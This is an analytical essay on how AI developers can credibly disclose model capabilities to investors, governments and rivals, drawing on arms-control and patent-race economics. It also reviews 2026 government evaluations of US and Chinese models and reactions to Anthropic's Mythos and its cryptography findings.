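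| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | The proven score | Hints about size and design | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes | The attested score | Very little | Only if someone breaks into the enclave |

Almost every row has a "yes" under possibility, and no technique will change that, because a rival who believes that a model does something must also believe that it can be done. Cryptography and careful evaluators protect the method and the means to copy, which are usually the more valuable secrets when a rival already suspects that the task is possible.

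### The same problem in arms control

States that want to limit their weapons have long had a similar difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to such limits, even though both sides would save money, because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon and another monitors it. The first state keeps its promise if

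δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches a secret programme in a given period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. G is the gain from success, S is the most the state could lose if the deal collapsed, and δ is a discount for the future. The right-hand side is the expected net gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which the state incurs if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if it fails and the monitors detect it.

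Suppose λ is 10%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10, and ignore the discount. Cheating brings an expected profit of 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. The expected penalty is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 4 when τ is one third, so inspections need at least a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. But with more openness, the monitoring state also learns more about its rival's weaknesses. Suppose inspections with a detection rate above 25% would reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Then no level of inspection would work. If that limit were 50%, any detection rate between a third and a half would work.

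Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could monitor by spying on each other, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections.

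They argue that the trade-off is worst when the thing inspected is near other secrets. For example, inspecting a few large uranium plants reveals much less than searching every base where soldiers might be assembling a warhead.

An AI developer can usually prove what a finished model can do without revealing how it was made, because the test needn't involve access to the training data, the code or the staff. Proving that it trained the model cheaply is riskier, because the evidence is in the training records, which are also what a rival would most like to read. Proving that it has nothing stronger in reserve would reveal even more, including projects that rivals had never heard of.

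## Deciding whether to prove a claim, and to whom

A developer that can prove a claim can publish the proof, show it privately to a chosen audience, or say nothing. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, studied firms that want to show how good their research is but can do so only in ways that also help competitors. In an earlier abstract from 1980, they described a firm that sells new shares to pay for a project and can't tell investors its secret outright, because the secret loses value as the firm reveals more of it. An AI developer raising money for its next model has the same problem. Whether it should publish depends largely on whether rivals would respond by giving up or by speeding up.

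### When proof discourages a rival and when it spurs one on

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms competing for a patent that requires two breakthroughs. Each firm chooses how hard to work at every moment, and more effort brings breakthroughs sooner but costs more. The difficulty of the research is *αr*/*v*, where *α* sets the cost of effort, *r* is the rate at which firms discount future income and *v* is the value of the patent.

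The table shows the rival's effort at a difficulty of 0.2, calculated from Kocourek's equations for a race in which both firms can see each other's progress.

| Rival's position | Effort while the claimant has no breakthrough | Effort once the claimant has one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough yet | 0.34 | 0.24 | −29% |
| One breakthrough | 0.53 | 0.72 | +36% |

Effort is worth less to a rival that has fallen behind, because it is less likely to win. A rival that is level works harder because it could lose the patent at any moment.

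In the more realistic version, progress is secret, but a firm can prove its first breakthrough without revealing how it made it. The firm doesn't know whether its rival is behind or level. Kocourek found that when research is hard (a difficulty above about 0.17), a firm reveals its breakthrough at once, because the rival is probably still behind and will stay there for some time. When the difficulty is below about 0.11, the firm never reveals its breakthrough, because the rival will soon catch up. Between those values, it reveals its breakthrough only some of the time. A firm never reveals a breakthrough after its rival has revealed one, since that would only make the rival work harder.

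A bigger prize makes secrecy more attractive. Doubling the value of the patent halves the difficulty, so a firm that would have revealed at once at a difficulty of 0.2 moves to 0.1 and never reveals. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, also find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way. If AI developers expect the winner to take most of the market, they have more reason to keep their breakthroughs secret.

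The firms in Kocourek's model already know that the patent is achievable. When firms don't know whether a goal is achievable, rivals learn from news of progress both that it probably is and that somebody is ahead of them. *Designing Dynamic Contests* calls these the encouragement effect and the competition effect. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied research milestones that carry both kinds of news. They found that firms disclose when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them, according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), firms announce a first success if it comes early enough in the race and suppress it otherwise. Song and Zhao (2021) found a similar pattern in *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, where firms first disclose, later withhold and finally quit.

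There is some evidence for both reactions in the drug industry. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) found that when a competitor disclosed that it had started an early-phase clinical trial, companies invested less in that area of medicine if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak.

News of a developer's progress gives a rival reason to work faster if the rival thinks it can still catch up, and reason to spend its money elsewhere if it doesn't. To discourage a rival, a developer therefore has to prove that its lead is too large to close, which is much harder than proving that its model is good. Few leads in AI look that large, given how soon open-weight developers catch up with the best closed models.

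The choices above are all made by a single firm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, presumably because racing ahead would no longer give any of them a private advantage. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they don't meet this condition. When only one laboratory slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

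### Warnings that hint at progress

Ding applies this reasoning to a laboratory that finds its model can do something dangerous. The laboratory can warn the people who could reduce the danger, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software, but its rival will hear the warning too. Ding assumes the rival can still compete for the lead.

The laboratory privately learns whether its tests have produced proof of a danger. It also knows whether it has passed an important research milestone. Ding calls a laboratory that has done so "advanced". If the laboratory has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the danger but doesn't mention the milestone. The rival sees only whether the laboratory published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

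In Ding's numerical example, one laboratory in five finds proof of a danger, and 70% of these laboratories are advanced, compared with 10% of the others. The rival gains 10 by accelerating if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, it loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 once the danger is confirmed, because rushing makes an accident that would hurt both companies more likely. After a warning, accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is at least 60% sure that the laboratory is advanced.

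If every laboratory with proof had to publish it, the rival would be 70% sure and would always accelerate. But these laboratories can stay silent. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. Either kind gains 4 from issuing a warning, minus a preparation cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

If the rival accelerated after every warning, an advanced laboratory would warn only if preparation cost less than 1, while the others would warn if it cost less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would do better not to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, every laboratory with proof would warn whenever preparation cost less than 4. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to accelerate every time.

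The only stable outcome is in between, where the rival is exactly 60% sure and is indifferent between accelerating and not. It accelerates after 60.6% of warnings, which is close to 60% only by coincidence. At that rate, 18% of advanced laboratories with proof publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. If two laboratories have identical evidence and each has a preparation cost of 3, the less advanced one warns the public and the advanced one stays silent.

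### Adding a confidential channel

Ding then lets the laboratory report to defenders in confidence, without the rival knowing. This reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival accelerates. It is indifferent between the two channels when the chance that the rival accelerates is 0.25/3, or 8.3%, and the rival ends up accelerating with that probability.

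The rival still believes that a public warning has a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, even though some advanced laboratories now report in confidence. If that belief fell lower, the rival would stop accelerating, and advanced laboratories would have no reason to avoid the public channel. They would return to it until the belief was back at 60%. The confidential channel therefore changes how often the rival accelerates, but not what it believes. An official who studied only the published warnings would see the same mix of advanced and weaker laboratories as before.

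The table shows how the outcome changes with how much a public warning is worth to the laboratory. The reduced chance of an accident is always worth 0.75, and an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity, supplies the rest. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6%.

| | No outside reward (value 0.75) | Reward of 3.25 (value 4) | Reward of 6.25 (value 7) | Value 4, with a confidential channel |
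|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's belief that the public warner is advanced | 60% | 60% | 60.9% | 60% |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 11.4% | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Advanced laboratories with proof that report it | 3.4% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3%, a third of them in confidence |
| Other laboratories with proof that report it | 5.3% | 28.3% | 50% | 32.6% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

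In Ding's set-up, a laboratory with no reward for warning does so only if the gain in safety outweighs the extra risk from a faster rival, so voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely. A larger reward leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival accelerate more often, and at a reward of 6.25 the warnings do more harm than good.

The fall from 60.6% to 8.3% depends heavily on the reward. Without it, adding the confidential channel would cut the rate only from 11.4% to 8.3%. Under Ding's numbers, another possible outcome once the channel exists is that nobody warns the public, because the rival would treat any public warning as a sign of progress.

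Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 fits this pattern only loosely. The company published benchmark results along with its warning, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cyber defenders a week later. Ding cautions that such a step may be purely defensive, and that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

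### When rivals suspect the warning

Unlike Ding's rival, real rivals may doubt the evidence of danger. Altman, for example, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" that month. A leading developer would benefit from scaring a competitor into slowing down, so the competitor has reason to suspect exaggeration.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this suspicion by modeling two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to fund a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because neither wants to fall behind, both wait for too high a level of risk before acting, and they fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. A laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence makes the problem worse, because the other learns to distrust whatever it shares.

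A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. But such a rival is probably also close behind in the race, and in Kocourek's model, rivals that have caught up are the ones that respond to proof by working harder. The developer can reduce suspicion by letting the rival or a trusted evaluator choose which tests to run, and by sharing the reassuring results along with the alarming ones.

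### Assumptions without evidence

Nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to proof of a competitor's progress. The rumour that prompted OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes is a single, ambiguous case. Zhang's research on drug companies shows that disclosure can push rivals either way, but this may not apply to AI, where a lead may last months rather than the years a clinical trial takes.

Ding assumes that advanced laboratories find danger more often than others and that a faster rival hurts them more. These assumptions are plausible but untested. If a faster rival hurt all laboratories equally, the advanced ones would no longer withhold more often. The numbers in the example are only illustrative, and the belief stays at exactly 60% only if every rival has the same threshold for accelerating. If their thresholds differ, a larger reward raises the belief somewhat, though less than it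 would if rivals didn't react.

Ding suggests two ways to get better evidence. One is to compare the date of a rival's response with the plans the rival had made before the warning. The other is to compare public warnings with confidential records of what laboratories found in their tests. An oversight body or an outside evaluator would have to hold those records, since the findings that matter most are the ones laboratories chose not to publish.

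### Choosing the audience, the evidence and the channel

The models disagree about when to disclose, but they suggest a procedure that a claimant can follow with its own estimates:

1. Name the audience whose decision matters, and the decision. "The public should know how good we are" doesn't identify either. "The ministry should patch its systems before June" identifies both.
2. Find the weakest evidence that would change that decision. Anything stronger usually reveals more without gaining anything.
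3. Price the secrecy cost, which covers all four kinds of loss to rivals: possibility, lead, method and means to copy. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* points out that disclosure can discourage a competitor and also make it more efficient, so the claimant should estimate both effects.
4. Choose the narrowest channel that carries the evidence to the audience.

When the audience is a rival, weak evidence can be enough. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies a player who can signal its resources before an opponent decides how much to invest in competing. Suppose the player is equally likely to have 1.2 or 0.5 units of resources, and the opponent gives up if it expects the player to have at least 1. With no signal, the opponent expects 0.85 and competes. A perfect test would make it give up half the time. A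 test that a strong player always passes and a weak one passes 40% of the time would make it give up 70% of the time, because its estimate after a pass is exactly 1. This works only if the player commits to the test before learning its own strength and the opponent knows how easy the test is.

A hypothetical developer has an unreleased model that designs computer chips. Its eight-month lead is worth $40 million a month. The developer wants a group of investors to pay for a new data centre, which would be worth $200 million to the developer. The investors think there is a 40% chance that the model is as good as the developer says, and they will pay if that rises to 70%.

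The developer could commission a private report on how the model does on tasks the developer chose. A strong model would get a good report 90% of the time, but because the developer chose the tasks, a weak model would also get a good report 40% of the time. A good report would raise the investors' estimate of the chance that the model is strong only to 60%. If the investors wrote the tasks, a strong model would still pass 90% of the time but a weak one only 15%. A pass would then raise their estimate to 80%, making this the weakest evidence considered here that would change their decision.

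The developer then has to guess how its main rival would react to the proof. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival is nearly level, in which case the rival would speed up and shorten the developer's lead by three months, a loss of $120 million. Otherwise the rival is far behind and would turn to another product, lengthening the lead by a month, a gain of $40 million. The expected cost of the rival finding out is 0.7 × 120 − 0.3 × 40, or $72 million.

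The developer puts the chance of a leak at 10% for the private report and 20% for the private test. A public API would shorten its lead by another two months through distillation, and publishing the weights would eliminate the lead. The table gives the results in millions of dollars and, for simplicity, includes the full secrecy cost even if the model fails the test.

| Option | Investors' estimate after a good result | Expected benefit | Secrecy cost | Evaluator's fee | Net |
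|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private report on the developer's tasks | 60% | 0 | 7 | 2 | −9 |
| Private test on the investors' tasks | 80% | 180 | 14 | 2 | 164 |
| The same test, with the result published | 80% | 180 | 72 | 2 | 106 |
| Public API | Above 95% | 200 | 152 | 0 | 48 |
| Published weights | Above 95% | 200 | 320 | 0 | −120 |

The private test is clearly the best choice. The API would convince the investors more thoroughly, but they don't need that much convincing. If the developer stayed silent, investors who knew that it could have taken the test might assume the worst, as in the unravelling argument.

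The ranking depends on the developer's guess at the chance that its rival is nearly level. If that chance were below 25%, publicity would help the developer on average. At 10%, publishing the test result would be worth $202 million, compared with $183 million for keeping it private. The developer can't observe its rival's unreleased models, so it is more likely to get this chance wrong than any other number in the calculation. If it is unsure, it should start with the private test, because it can publish the result later but can't undo publication.

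## What governments and rivals have believed

Officials and rival developers rarely say how likely they think a claim is to be true. Outsiders can try to judge this from their actions, but a government may act on a claim it doubts, because ignoring a true warning can do far more harm than heeding a false one.

An expensive response to a warning is much better evidence that an official believes it than a cheap response is. Suppose the official thinks the warning has a probability *p* of being true, acting on it costs *C*, and acting prevents a loss of *L* if the warning is true. The official should act if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. A meeting with bank executives might cost $1 million in everyone's time and prevent $1 billion of damage, so it is worth holding if the warning has even a 0.1% chance of being true. Replacing a bank's encryption several years early might cost $200 million and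 prevent the same damage, which requires a probability of at least 20%.

### Testing a rival's model directly

A government that can download a foreign model can test it instead of relying on the developer's claims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones. Kimi scored 93% on one set of school mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40%, the same as an older DeepSeek model and far below GPT-5's 74%.

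The following April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was "about 8 months" behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI's figure comes from item response theory, a method developed for comparing students who answer questions of differing difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

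pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record. It weights five subject areas equally. On its final scale, as on Arena's, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek V4 should succeed 50% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. On an easy task with a difficulty of 400, the figures are 91% and 99%, so a test made up of easy tasks can make a large gap look small.

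CAISI estimates the lag by comparing DeepSeek V4's score with those of earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months before. If GPT-5.5 marks the American frontier when DeepSeek V4 came out, the frontier had risen by about 460 points in those eight months, or 58 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4's score changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks, much less than the choice of tests does.

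| Test | Public tasks? | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32%, estimated from a subset | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% | 6 |
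| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| Three mathematics contests, averaged | Yes | 96% | 98% | 2 |

Outsiders can't check the PortBench result, because CAISI wrote the test and keeps it private. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to confirm that it was running the model properly. The widest gap is on a public test, which anyone with DeepSeek V4's weights can rerun. CAISI built that test too, so a sceptic could still distrust its choice of tasks.

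### Whether CAISI's tests are neutral

CAISI has a national interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and its job includes helping to keep the United States in the lead. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

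CAISI's later work contains some evidence against deliberate bias. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so an evaluator that wanted GLM-5.2 to look weak could have used its own prompt instead.

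However, foreign readers can check only half of the comparison. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights, so someone in Beijing can rerun those tests. But CAISI tested the closed American models with their outer safety filters switched off, and someone in Beijing can't buy those versions.

The estimate of the lag is less precise than it sounds. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Some of China's apparent two-month gain since DeepSeek V4 may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other on every test outside hacking, and the GLM-5.2 report had no abstract-reasoning test, an area where DeepSeek V4 had done badly. NIST itself has warned that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

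A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a capabilities index built on the same theory. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A model seven points behind is six months behind at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one.

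Other sources give smaller gaps. Epoch AI estimated a four-month gap for open-weight models in early 2026, half CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. That figure is consistent with CAISI's, because a few percentage points can represent many months of progress on tests where both models score near the maximum.

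A popular ranking and a government test can also give conflicting impressions of the same model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported on 18 July that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly behind in hacking. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41. Both results can be right, since designing a web page and breaking into a browser are different tasks. The two institutes called their assessment preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall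 hacking score was based only on this test.

American officials don't all want the same answer, either. A Commerce Secretary can take credit for a large lead, while legislators who want restrictions on Chinese models have more reason to stress how good those models are. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee say that cost, customisation and "near-frontier performance" are driving American companies to adopt Chinese models. They also argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Few readers would describe a model eight months behind as both "near-frontier" and "trailing far behind", so each speaker's choice of words probably reflects the policy they wanted as well as the evidence.

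### The first reactions to Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large American banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. By 10 April, the Bank of Canada had met Canada's main lenders about the same model.

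The public evidence on 7 April came from Anthropic and consisted of test results, a few repaired flaws that outsiders could reproduce, and fingerprints of other flaws that they couldn't yet check. Officials may have seen more, because Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them before the announcement.

The meeting is weak evidence that officials believed the claim. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, so warning them took little effort. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk, and had no obvious reason to promote its product. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which sounds more like officials were being careful than that they were convinced.

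Security researchers asked for better evidence. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". He thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but it had not said how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. He and Lie called for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers.

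Schneier and Lie also pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws but doesn't refute it, because finding a flaw is easier after someone has published where it is.

By June Schneier had gone further, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it had become common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, "which is just not true". One reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he was criticising Anthropic for withholding. The reader had a point, since a lack of evidence for a claim is a reason to doubt it but does not show that it is false.

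A month later, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 included scores for Mythos Preview. On the browser test, Mythos scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's other hacking test, Mythos scored 66% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, a difference small enough to be chance. Mythos therefore had a real lead in at least one kind of attack, but not in all. These results don't settle the dispute with Schneier, who was writing about finding new flaws in real software. The browser test gives the model a known flaw to exploit, and the other test uses puzzles with planted weaknesses.

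When Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing", in a remark Ding traces to an interview with Core Memory, he could have believed that Mythos was strong and still have thought that Anthropic was using fear to sell it. The remark alone suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, doubted the warning, but OpenAI's conduct is consistent with believing it. OpenAI had been running a restricted programme for cyber defenders since February, so it didn't need Anthropic to convince it that such models were possible. In April it announced its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and, by Schneier and Lie's account, called it too dangerous for general release.

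### Access before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

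The order is a way to get evidence about future models in general, so officials could support it without believing any developer's claim about a particular one. A government has as much reason to want early access if it suspects the claims are exaggerated as if it fears they are true.

The withdrawal is better evidence of belief, because it interrupted a leading American company's business for 19 days. By then, AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview and Anthropic had opened its ledger of software flaws, so officials no longer had to rely on the April announcement. CAISI is in the same department and may already have had the scores it published on 8 July. But the order of events doesn't show which evidence, if any, persuaded the department. Moderate suspicion may also have been enough for officials to act, since they could reverse the decision within weeks and Anthropic bore most of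 the cost.

In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Developers' rivals don't know what officials tested, so they can't treat government approval as proof of what a model can do.

### Evidence that persuaded cryptographers

Cryptographers have had stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack found with Mythos Preview that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. HAWK had been open to attempts to break it since 2022 and had survived two rounds of expert review. It was publicly withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement. qtonicquantum notes that HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics. The withdrawal is unusually good evidence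 that the attack works because the designers had strong reason to look for a mistake.

In November Anthropic had results about a more important target, lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions. NIST has based its ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards on it to protect data against future quantum computers. Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on the 30th, with proofs checked in Lean. Rumours of a "bombshell" had been circulating for days, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

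The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG concluded that the computation needed for the new quantum attack on certain lattice problems grows much more slowly with key length than expected. But at the key sizes in NIST's standards, the group found, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible.

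An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). When *n* is 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new one is useless. When *n* is 65,536, the new attack is faster, taking 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps instead of 2¹⁶³⁸⁴, but nobody uses keys that long.

CIRG recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. It also expected researchers to improve the attack soon. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a 1 December article for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) likewise concluded that the results do not break lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to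 pay attention* that reviewers thought current data remained safe. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Lean could confirm the theorems, but only people who knew the standards could judge whether the theorems mattered. Anthropic gave some of those people two weeks' notice, so a reasoned assessment was available as soon as the news broke. The officials could accept every theorem and still see no immediate threat, so their decision not to change the standards doesn't mean they doubted the results.

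### Acting on evidence the public can't see

That same week, American agencies responded much more forcefully to unpublished discoveries. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

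Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises the government for not saying which encryption methods the discoveries affect, and wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

The public has to take the discoveries on trust, but several actions suggest that those who have seen the evidence believe it. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The two companies are rivals, so neither would gain much by vouching for a discovery the other had made up. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has already halted the companies' AI research into cryptography. The NSA would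 have little reason to do this if it thought the discoveries were marketing.

The call to replace old encryption is weaker evidence, because organisations already needed to replace it before large quantum computers arrive. Doing that work sooner costs much less than doing unnecessary work, so the agencies could justify the advice even if they had doubts. Eight technology companies, including Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the guidance, but they could have done so for the same reason, without having seen the weaknesses.

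### What Chinese developers and officials believe

Chinese developers seem to believe released American models are worth copying. If Anthropic's distillation allegations are true, several of them collected Claude's answers on a large scale. But anyone with access could test those models, so their interest in copying them isn't evidence of how they judge claims they can't check.

Chinese publications have been selective about American assessments. In September, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) republished a translation of a CNAS report that put Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind, under a headline that presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks. The translators' introduction warned that the report did not represent objective fact and asked readers to approach it critically. American estimates also vary. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026)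 suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Some claims by American companies may matter less to Chinese developers than those companies assume. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. A company trying to sell a cheap model to manufacturers might believe a rival's claims about an unreleased system and still not change its plans.

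These sources don't show whether officials in Beijing believe what American companies say about unreleased models. The officials' public denials of distillation are about Chinese conduct, and newspaper estimates of the gap are about models that people can already use. Public silence isn't evidence of disbelief, because a government that believed such a claim might respond in secret, by moving chips or researchers to a new project.
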